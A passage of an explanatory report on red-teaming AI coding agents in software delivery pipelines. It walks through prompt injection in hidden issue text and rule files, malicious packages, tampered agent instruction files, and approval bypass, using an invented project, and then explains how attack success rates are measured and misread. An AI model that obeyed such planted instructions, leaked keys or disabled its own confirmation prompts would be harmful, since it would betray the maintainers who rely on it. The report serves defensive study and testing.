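# Red-teaming AI software delivery pipelines: prompt injection, dependency, configuration and approval attacks

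## How AI agents take part in software delivery, and where they can be attacked

Software delivery turns a change in source code into a release that people can install. Most projects automate it with a delivery pipeline (CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery), which takes each change through review, build, testing and release. For years these steps ran only fixed scripts written by the maintainers. Many pipelines now also run AI coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and change code through tools. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted roughly 30,300 pipeline files on the code-hosting site GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent for use in pipelines, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Some of those files surely belong to dormant projects, so the counts give only a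 sense of scale.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its operator's consent, to learn how it fails before a hostile party does. A red team testing a delivery pipeline picks a goal, such as stealing a credential or getting a flawed change into a release, and tries to reach it from a stated starting position. The team usually reports the share of attempts that succeeded, called the attack success rate.

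Pipelines had injection flaws before they used agents. If a pipeline pasted an issue's title into a shell command, a stranger could write a title that the shell would run as code. That attack depends on exact syntax, but Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that an attacker can change what an agent does with an ordinary sentence.

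### One change, from issue to release

Ferrybook, an invented example, is an open-source library that reads ferry timetables. Its maintainers keep the code on GitHub and publish each release to a package registry, a public index from which developers' tools download packages by name. They run three agents. One sorts new issues, one writes small fixes and adds packages when needed, and one reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to the main branch. Small changes merge automatically once the review agent approves them and the tests pass. A human approves every release.

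A user opens an issue reporting that Ferrybook crashes on timetables that include 29 February. The issue triggers a workflow, a file in the repository that lists jobs for GitHub to run. Each job gets a runner, the machine or container where its steps run. The triage job pastes the issue's title and body below the maintainers' instruction to pick a label, then sends the combined text to the agent.

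The agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software around the model that loads its instructions, checks permissions and runs its tool calls. When people say that an agent "ran a command", the model wrote a request for that command and the harness carried it out, using whatever was available on the runner. That usually includes an access token, a string that works like a password and lets its holder act on the repository within set permissions. Picking labels requires very few permissions, and maintainers can limit the token to those because once a workflow lists any permissions, GitHub sets all unlisted ones to no access, except read access to metadata.

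The triage agent answers "small fix". A script in the next job reads that answer and starts the coding agent, which also reads the issue, along with the source code and AGENTS.md. AGENTS.md is an instruction file, which the harness loads from the repository as trusted guidance for the agent. In Ferrybook, it explains how to run the tests and which coding style to follow. The coding agent decides that the library needs a package for handling dates and adds one. The package manager downloads it and updates the lockfile, which records each package's exact version and usually a cryptographic hash of its contents, so that later builds install the same packages. The agent then opens a pull request.

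The review agent reads the pull request's title, description and changed files, even when a stranger submits it from a fork (a copy of the repository under another account). Under the ordinary trigger, according to GitHub's older documentation, a fork's run gets a read-only token unless the maintainers have changed a setting. Ferrybook uses a second trigger, pull_request_target, for which GitHub grants a token that can read and write, even when the pull request comes from a public fork. Isbarov and colleagues explain that a fork's run under the ordinary trigger can't access the repository's stored secrets, including the model's API key, so projects that want automatic review of outside work tend to choose the riskier trigger.

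After the merge, a maintainer reads a summary of the changes and approves the release, and a final job uploads the new version to the registry.

| Step | What the agent or job reads | Who can write it | What the runner holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Issue title, body and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | Token for editing issues; model key |
| Coding | The issue; source and instruction files; package pages; error output | Anyone (the issue); maintainers (the files); package authors (the pages, and the output of their code) | Token for writing branches and opening pull requests; model key |
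| Review | Pull request text, changed files, the instruction file on that branch | Anyone who can open a pull request | Token for commenting, approving and merging; model key |
| Build and test | The changed code and every package in the lockfile | The pull request's author; package authors | Read-only token |
| Release | Main branch; summary of changes | Maintainers, and indirectly everyone above | Token for publishing to the registry |

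Ferrybook's maintainers could limit who can start an agent, but few ready-made components include a way to do this. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable components from GitHub's "AI-assisted" category and related searches, and found that only 21 let a maintainer restrict callers by identity. Of the 1,033, 301 did not use a language model, but even if all 21 are among the remaining 732, that is under 3%. Among the ten components that other projects reuse most, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's have such a control, and a workflow can set it to admit everybody. Maintainers who use any of the other eight have to write the check themselves.

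### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

In the triage job, the maintainers' sentence is an instruction and the issue is data, but nothing in the model enforces that difference. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and predicts the next token.

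Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to favour some sources over others or by marking outside text as data. David C argues that these methods can't rule an attack out, because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they search workflows for flaws. They don't count a line in the prompt telling the agent to ignore injected instructions as a safeguard, because it sits in the same text that the attacker is contributing to.

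David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, it is most useful to ask what the model can do once someone has confused it. He endorses a rule of thumb from an online exchange that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Ferrybook breaks this rule because its coding agent reads text from strangers and then writes to branches that those strangers cannot write to.

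In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent with all three follows an attacker's instructions, it can fetch a secret and send it out. Ferrybook's code is public, but even its triage agent, the most basic in the pipeline, meets all three conditions, because the runner holds tokens and a model key, strangers write the issues, and the agent can post public comments. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid the combination altogether, since an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack to get past filters that claim to catch 95% of them.

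The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent with no secrets and no outside channel can still write a flaw into the code or approve one. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to agents and found 43 attacks. Nineteen sought secrets. Another 16 tried to use the agent's privileges for something else, such as hiding a backdoor in a requested feature. Removing one part of the trifecta would do little to stop that second group.

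### Four classes of attack

A prompt injection attack tries to make an agent treat outside content as if it were the operator's instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts these attacks by how they reach the agent: direct injection, indirect injection, and attacks on the protocols that connect agents to outside tools. In direct injection, the attacker addresses the system through its main input, as a user would. In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads as part of its task. Willison reserves the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls it "jailbreaking" when someone tricks a model directly. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear on some public repositories, where anyone can call an agent by mentioning it in a comment,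 because the comment is both a user's request and a stranger's text.

Indirect prompt injection is the natural attack on Ferrybook. An attacker files a believable bug report and adds instructions inside an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display to the maintainer but the agent receives in the raw text. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can cause damage. The agent may misuse its own tools, or it may have no dangerous tools but return an answer that a later script trusts. Ferrybook's triage agent returns a label, and one label starts the coding agent, so an attacker who can sway that answer gets the same issue in front of a far more powerful agent. Attackers can also use package documentation, because outsiders control the pages that Ferrybook's coding agent reads.

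Security researchers treat a coding agent's bad output differently from a chatbot's bad answer because the agent can act on it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a user can read harmful text and reject it, whereas a coding agent may already have run the command, edited the file or installed the package.

Dependency substitution means getting the pipeline to install a package, version or source that the attacker chose. The attack crosses the boundary between a registry where almost anyone can publish and the code that the project runs. Many package managers execute setup code from a package during installation, so a bad package can act on the runner before anyone calls a function in it. Agents introduce a variant called slopsquatting. A model sometimes names a package that does not exist in the registry, which researchers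 call package hallucination, and an attacker who learns which names come up can register one for agents to install. A lockfile protects against a later swap of a package that the project has already chosen, but if the agent chooses a bad package in the first place, the lockfile pins that package.

In configuration drift, the settings or instructions in force when the pipeline runs differ from the ones somebody reviewed. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when a workflow refers to an outside component by a movable version label and the component's owner updates it. The boundary is between reviewed and unreviewed configuration, and Ferrybook's weak point is AGENTS.md. The maintainers reviewed the copy on the main branch, but the review job checks out the pull request's version of the repository, and the harness loads the copy it finds there. An outsider's unmerged contribution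 thus supplies trusted instructions to the agent that is about to judge it. Isbarov and colleagues identify this as a separate way in from text in a pull request's description. Such an attack is also a prompt injection, so studies may file it under drift, for how the text came to be trusted, or under injection, for how it affects the model.

Approval bypass crosses the boundary between proposing an action and putting it into effect, because an action that needs approval takes effect without a valid approval covering it. Suppose Ferrybook's maintainer approves a release, another change merges an hour later, and the release job builds the newest code. The release then includes a change that the approval didn't cover. If a maintainer reads a malicious change and wrongly approves it, that is human error rather than a bypass, because the control operated. The case is less clear when an attacker's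 text causes the review agent to approve a change, because the record shows an approval but it is hard to call it valid.

The attack classes combine easily. Suppose an attacker wrote the 29 February report and hid text in it that recommends a date package the attacker has published. The triage agent labels the issue a small fix, as it would have done without the hidden text. The coding agent follows the recommendation and installs the package, whose setup code adds a paragraph to AGENTS.md. The agent then commits all the changed files to its branch, so the added paragraph remains after the job ends and the runner is deleted. The review agent's harness loads the altered file, which narrows what the agent looks at. The review agent approves the change, the tests pass and the change merges. On release day, a human reads a tidy summary and approves the release.

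Ferrybook could break this chain by loading instruction files only from the main branch, switching off setup code, or having a person approve each new package. Taking away the agent's command line would help less than one might expect, because Liu and colleagues report that attacks can still succeed by writing harmful calls into source code that developers later run as part of normal work. The step from injected text to altered settings has already occurred in a real product. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft patched in August 2025, where injected text led the assistant to edit a settings file, turning off the confirmation prompts for all its later actions.

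### The usual attacker

Most of this research assumes an outsider with few privileges. Isbarov and colleagues assume an attacker who can open pull requests from a fork, comment on issues and add files to a pull request's branch, but cannot push to the main branch, read stored secrets or act as an administrator. Wang and colleagues assume much the same and also rule out a compromise of GitHub, the runners, the model provider or a maintainer's account. Studies of dependencies also assume the attacker can publish a package, which on most public registries requires little more than an account.

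GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it, and Isbarov and colleagues exclude projects that use this setting from their tests. The attack fails if the maintainer withholds approval, because the agent never starts, but approval neither restricts the agent nor cleans the contribution, so an approved run is as exposed as one that was never held. The setting is a real defence, but a project that uses it loses the automatic service it installed the agent to get.

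GitHub's engineers made a harsher assumption when designing their own product for running agents. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not and will abuse legitimate channels. It also notes that the steps of an ordinary pipeline share a single trust domain, so one bad component can do wide damage. The product's documentation, *Security Architecture*, likewise allows for an adversary who already controls a container inside the system. An exercise based on these assumptions measures how far the damage spreads after a break-in, so its results are not interchangeable with those from the outsider model, which tests whether a stranger can break in at all.

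Nakibly and Babo's census gives some reason to start with an outsider as the attacker. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, which any account can open. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project ran, most often the triage agent, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the workflow file first. Such attacks are rare, at about one per 3.3 million items, but the census counted only hidden text and would miss instructions written in plain view.

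## How an attack success rate is defined, calculated and misread

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attack trials divided by the number of valid trials. A trial is valid if the attack had a chance to work and the red team could tell whether it did. It succeeds if it meets the success condition, a test that the team sets in advance, such as "the model key appears in a public comment".

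Two teams can follow this definition and still count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreaking studies usually report the share of goals the attacker reached. A study may try one goal 50 times and count it as a success if any try works. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which has no definite value until someone specifies the attacker, the range of goals and what success means. Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities.

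An attack success rate can vary widely depending on its denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of them with coding agents working in software repositories. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission, and 100% of models were compromised at least once. The organisers report successes per try, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rate per submission would make the models look weaker, because participants could hold back tries they had seen fail.

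### How far an attack gets

Suppose a red team hides text in a Ferrybook bug report that tells the triage agent to post the model key as a comment. This text, called the payload, first has to reach the model. The model then has to follow it by requesting a command, and the harness has to execute that command. Finally, the harm has to occur, which here means the key becomes public.

The team makes 44 runs. In four of them, its own script fails to file the issue, so the agent never receives the payload and the runs are invalid. In 14 of the remaining 40, the model requests the command. The harness blocks five of these requests and executes nine. Five of the nine resulting comments contain the wrong string, and four contain the key. The ASR for these 40 runs is 35%, 22.5% or 10%, depending on whether the team counts requests, executions or leaks as successes.

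Published benchmarks also show a gap between how often agents engage with an attack and how often it succeeds. In *ANGLER* (2026), which tests agents that browse the web, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but attackers reached their objective in only 17.1%. WASP, a benchmark that places attacks in issues on the code-hosting site GitLab and in posts on Reddit, has a separate rate for each stage. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that WASP's intermediate rate counts agents that turn to the attacker's task at any point, while its end-to-end rate counts those that complete it. The end-to-end rate is the better guide to what a project would lose today. The intermediate rate is more useful to someone who plans to give the agent more permissions, since the model may already be following the attacker and failing only at the last step.

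Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's resistance. In one of WASP's original tasks, the user asks the agent to post a comment on an issue saying that the team is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the payload, and replaces the task with one that requires reading it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) says that an agent may appear to resist an injection only because following it is too much work, so it includes an easier attack in which the agent only has to click a link. A rate that is low for either reason could rise with a more thorough or more capable agent.

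When a payload doesn't arrive, the team needs to record why. If Ferrybook removes HTML comments from issues before the agent reads them, a defence has worked and the trial counts as a failed attack. If the team's script broke, the trial doesn't count at all. *Prismata* (2026), which describes a defence for web agents, distinguishes attacks that failed from attacks the defence stopped. With the defence on, the average ASR fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, but the defence itself neutralised only 93.1% of attacks. In some of the others, the agent ignored the injected content on its own.

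### Checking the final state or asking a model

A red team can check whether an attack succeeded by writing a script that inspects the final state of the system, for example by searching the comments for the key or the lockfile for the attacker's package. It can instead have a language model judge a record of the run, which is easier to set up when success is hard to express as a rule.

In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) prefer to judge attacks on coding agents by running the code, because an agent that agrees to a harmful request may still write code that doesn't work. They run the agent's code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and use scripts to check the outcome in 810 test cases. They use a model judge for 160 cases that ask for malware and keyword matching for another 182. They mostly give the agent the risky request directly, so their success rates don't apply to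 indirect injection.

Judges can disagree almost completely about whether the same attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across 150 combinations of request and model, a keyword check that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model following a written scoring guide counted 4 (2.7%). Of the 50 final responses the researchers read from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, so the keyword check can count it as a success even though it doesn't help anyone do harm.

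The language model wasn't always the strictest judge. For a jailbreak that uses a science-fiction story, it counted 37.3% of responses as successes, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. To find out, a team needs independent labels for individual responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues work out how a judge's errors bias the rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the judge will report

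TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. When attacks rarely work, false positives can outnumber real successes. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate will be 5.9%.

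Scripts miss whatever their writers didn't think to look for, and some success conditions are poorly suited to scripts. In the competition, attackers usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and also hide it from the user. A script looked for the harmful tool call, and a model judge scored the agent's final message for signs of that action. The organisers set the judge's pass mark at 7 out of 10 based on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. The script checked for calls, not their effects, and in some scenarios a language model simulated what the tools returned. A success there shows only that the agent made the call. Pipeline red teams need a model judge less, because an installed package or a merged commit leaves a record that a script can find.

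### A scorecard for Ferrybook

The results below are invented. A red team has tested Ferrybook against all four classes of attack, with a success condition for each.

| Attack class | Success condition | Successes / valid trials | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Model key appears in a public comment | 4 / 40 | 10% | 4.0–23.1% |
| Dependency substitution | Runner installs the team's test package | 12 / 40 | 30% | 18.1–45.4% |
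| Configuration drift | Review agent skips a required check after loading an altered AGENTS.md | 18 / 20 | 90% | 69.9–97.2% |
| Approval bypass | A commit added after approval merges under the old approval | 0 / 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |

The team could summarize these results in at least three ways. Pooling all trials gives 34 of 120, or 28.3%. Averaging the four class rates gives 32.5%. Counting classes with at least one success gives three of four, or 75%.

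The pooled rate depends on how many trials the team ran in each attack class. If it had run 40 configuration trials instead of 20 and 90% had again succeeded, the pooled rate would be 37.1%, with no change to Ferrybook. Averaging the class rates removes that effect but treats a leaked key and a skipped check as equally important. The four separate rows are more useful than any of the totals because they show that configuration attacks work nine times in ten, and an attacker who reads the workflow file is likely to choose that route.

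The last column accounts for the small number of trials. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion, and it gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the counts. For s successes in n trials, with p̂ = s/n, the limits are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If there are no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²). For 0 of 20 that is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%, so the approval result is compatible with a bypass that works one time in six. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would have no width at all here and would suggest certainty. To bring the Wilson upper limit below 1%, the team would need 381 trials without a success.

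Comparing two defences takes more trials than people tend to expect. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 60% to 35%. He had 43 scenarios, and the attacks rarely succeeded against the model he tested, so he declined to name a best defence.

The Wilson formula also assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success, but red teams often run one scenario several times. Suppose the 20 approval trials consist of four scenarios with five runs each. If all runs of a scenario end the same way, the team has only four independent results, and the upper limit for 0 successes in 4 is 49%. New scenarios would narrow that range more than further runs of the old ones. If Ferrybook withdraws an approval by a fixed rule whenever the branch changes,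 the team will learn more from reading the rule than from repeating the test.

### Success within several attempts

An attacker who can open one issue on Ferrybook can open ten. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. An attack success rate that seems tolerable for one issue may therefore be unacceptable for a public repository that anyone can write to.

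Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeated five attacks 25 times each against an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relay benchmark figures for two later models.

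| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The most likely reason is that p varies between scenarios. If half of all scenarios always succeed and half never do, the average success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand. Using an average p in the formula overstates the result whenever scenarios differ. A team can avoid this by applying the formula to each scenario separately and then averaging the results, or by making the k attempts and counting.

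The average success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine whether the success rate over repeated attempts rises or falls. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful requests while varying temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

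Repeated attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who reads the agent's public reply can improve the next attempt, and a change that a payload makes to AGENTS.md on a branch is still there on the next run. If a maintainer notices the first attempt and blocks the account, later attempts are less likely to succeed.

Attack success rates are not comparable when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in an earlier study, which reported a rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The study had used 392 responses per request for its own method but only one for the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. They also found that asking Llama 2 the same harmful questions 50 times at a high temperature, without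 a jailbreak, produced a rate of 83%.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static attack uses fixed text, often from earlier research, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence or to earlier failures. Developers of defences have mostly tested against static attacks, but a low ASR in those tests is weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported ASRs near zero, using methods that try candidate texts, score the results and improve on the best. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The ASR exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences.

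Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive search more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive search. Adaptive search succeeded less often, 71% of the time, against PIGuard, a detector that screens text before the model reads it. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

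Nasr and colleagues measured these rates using a strong attacker, who is assumed to have large computing resources and, when attacking detectors, uses the detector's confidence score to guide the search. They set out to learn whether each defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes, and they warn against ranking the defences by these rates because the benchmarks differ. A rate of 95% therefore means that a project shouldn't rely on the defence to stop a determined attacker, but not that 95 of the next 100 malicious issues would work on a project that uses it.

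An adaptive search also makes many attempts, so part of the rise could come from repetition rather than tailoring. CAISI's red team largely separated the two by developing attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and measuring them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. *MUZZLE* (2026) found a similar gap with web agents, where its adaptive attacks had an 86.7% success rate on objectives where WASP's fixed templates had 20%, although it made only ten runs per application.

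Fixed attacks remain useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old vulnerability, but their origin matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. The competition's organisers published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but did not transfer to any closed-source model, so a score of 0% on that set is almost no evidence that a closed-source model is robust.

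Reviews sometimes confuse attack success rates with other measures. In the abstract of their review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot report attack success rates of over 85% against state-of-the-art defences when attackers adapt. The body of the review contains no such pooled rate. The 85% figure in the body comes from MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on a protocol that connects agents to tools, and is the share of attacks that compromise at least one platform. That share can be far higher than the success rate across all combinations of attack and platform. If 17 of 20 attacks each work on exactly one of four platforms, the share is 85%, but only 17 of the 80 combinations succeed, which is 21%.

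The review's table of adaptive results also differs from the study it cites. It lists 89% for PIGuard, where Nasr and colleagues report 71%, and 78% for Model Armor, where they report more than 90%. It also includes TaskTracker, which is not one of the 12 defences in that study. The original paper is the safer source for these figures.

### Faults in the test itself

A team can choose a sensible success condition and still get a wrong attack success rate because its test software is faulty. Shaw audited one indirect injection benchmark and found four defects. The benchmark's agents handled email, files and a database, but a pipeline test could easily have the same defects.

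The first defect was that the software inserted a payload only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the payload and gave no warning. Of the 43 payloads, 39 never reached the agent, yet all 43 scenarios counted as attacks. Failing to deliver payloads would normally lower an ASR, but here the agent met the test environment's default content instead, so the results measured one crude static payload repeated dozens of times.

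The scoring was also wrong, because it recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with it. An agent that ignored the attack and queried the database for its legitimate task counted as compromised. The equivalent mistake at Ferrybook would be to count a dependency attack as successful whenever the coding agent runs the package manager. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs by both methods. Judging by tool name gave a success rate of 21.7% (about 56 runs), and checking the arguments of each call gave 1.2% (about 3 runs).

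Another defect distorted the measurement of how much defences interfere with legitimate work. The benchmark counted every failed legitimate task against the defence, even if the task needed a file that the test environment didn't contain. It also gave a model that couldn't call tools the worst possible score for blocking legitimate work. When Shaw tested a small coding model that failed all ten of his simplest tool tasks, he reported its security as unmeasurable, since an agent that can't act will have a low ASR whatever its defences.

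Finally, the benchmark saved only percentages and no record of individual tool calls, so nobody could have found the other faults from its published results. Shaw's replacement software saves a full record of each run. It also will not start if a payload has no valid location, if the agent's task would never lead it to the payload, or if the attacker's goal is impossible to meet.

The drop from 21.7% to 1.2% is strong evidence because only the scoring changed. A larger correction, for a small Llama model, calls for more caution because both the attacks and the scoring changed. The benchmark had reported an ASR of 62.8%. Shaw used different, subtler payloads and measured 0 of 43, even though the model reached the injected content in 41 of those scenarios. The Wilson upper limit for 0 of 43 is 8.2%, and he tested only static attacks. He also worked alone and audited a single benchmark, so his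 results establish that scoring errors can be very large, but not how common they are.

### What a usable report states

To apply an ASR to their own pipeline, readers need to know what produced it. The entries below show Ferrybook's invented injection result with enough detail to do that.

| Item | Ferrybook's entry for prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Any GitHub account; can open issues but not push code; has read the workflow file; fixed payloads |
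| Versions | Exact model and harness versions, workflow commit, token permissions |
| Success condition | Model key appears in a public comment; a script checks |
| Counts | 44 runs, 4 invalid because the issue was not filed; of 40 valid runs, 14 requests, 9 executions, 4 leaks |
| Attempts | 8 scenarios, 5 valid runs each; 2 scenarios leaked the key at least once |
| Benign utility | 57 of 60 ordinary issues received the right label |
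| Severity | Key holder can run up charges until the maintainers revoke it |

The versions row has to cover more than the model's name. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

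A report that gives the number of attempts also needs to state the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR). In tests of its browser agent, Anthropic gives its own adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and explains that it calculates ASR as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. Without that explanation, a reader could mistake the ASR for the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which would normally be much higher.

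Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with a defence in place. Ferrybook could reduce its ASR to zero by switching off the triage agent, so a low ASR means little unless the agent still does its job. The team should also measure utility during attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* notes that an agent can carry out the attacker's task and then finish the user's, so a completed user task doesn't prove that the attack failed.

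Severity should be reported separately because a success rate measures only frequency. CAISI's 57% success rate for a single attempt is an average over five attacker tasks, including sending a harmless email, running a malicious script, and stealing the user's largest files for ransom. The script task succeeded often and had serious consequences. The theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that defenders should still plan for it because a single success would do so much harm.

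## Benchmark experiments with poisoned issues, rule files and error messages

In a benchmark experiment, researchers build a test project, place an attack where the agent will read it, and run the agent many times. They can reset the project after every run and change one thing at a time, which is hard to do in a live pipeline. But the attack success rate depends on the project, the user's request and the agent's permissions, all of which the researchers choose.

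The attacker's text can arrive through a rule file, an issue or an error message. Most of the benchmark experiments use agents that developers run on their own machines, so the closest match in Ferrybook is the coding agent.

### Instructions in rule files

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, takes instructions from files called rule files. Developers often copy them from public collections, so an attacker who alters a shared copy can reach everyone who downloads it. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took five rule files from a popular collection, paired each with a small open-source project, and added one malicious instruction at a time. Their test framework, AIShellJack, has 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The commands in these payloads come from a library that security teams use to test whether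 their monitoring detects intrusions. The researchers removed openly hostile words from the descriptions, because a real attacker would disguise the purpose and because such words alone could trigger a refusal.

They then asked the editor to reorganise the project's code according to the rules, and logged the terminal commands it ran. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both set to run commands without asking the user. In Cursor's auto mode, where Cursor picks the model, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. On one of the projects, they also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors. The lowest rate on that project was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini, and the highest was 83.4%, for Cursor's auto mode. They made 2,826 runs, one for each payload in each of nine set-ups.

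The 83.4% is a share of all 314 payloads, according to the paper's breakdown of outcomes, although the text describes it as a share of the runs in which Cursor executed a command. Cursor ran no command for 12.1% of payloads and only harmless commands for 4.5%, and these shares and the 83.4% add up to 100%. About 262 payloads therefore succeeded, or about 95% of those for which Cursor ran any command. However, the breakdown gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini where the text gives 76.8%, and its column for Cursor with Claude adds up to 103.8%, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

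The success condition was loose. A script compared the editor's commands with the expected one and counted a success if a fifth of the parts matched, or if any matching part did more than routine set-up. Two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found that the script had classified 99.1% of them correctly, but that only 89.6% of the successful attacks completed the whole intended action. If the same share holds for the 83.4% of payloads counted as successes, about 75% of payloads did everything the attacker wanted.

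Attack success also varied with the type of harm. In auto mode, commands that survey the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, while commands that send data out succeeded in 25 of 45 runs (55.6%). The data-sending sample is small, but it matters most to a project worried about stolen credentials.

The main limit on these results is that commands were approved automatically, and a user who read each one could stop some of them. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the agent would write the harmful command into a source file instead of running it, and found the malicious pattern in its output in 277 of 314 runs (88.2%). A developer could still notice that code before running it. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and newer versions of both editors may behave differently.

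### Issues that carry an attack

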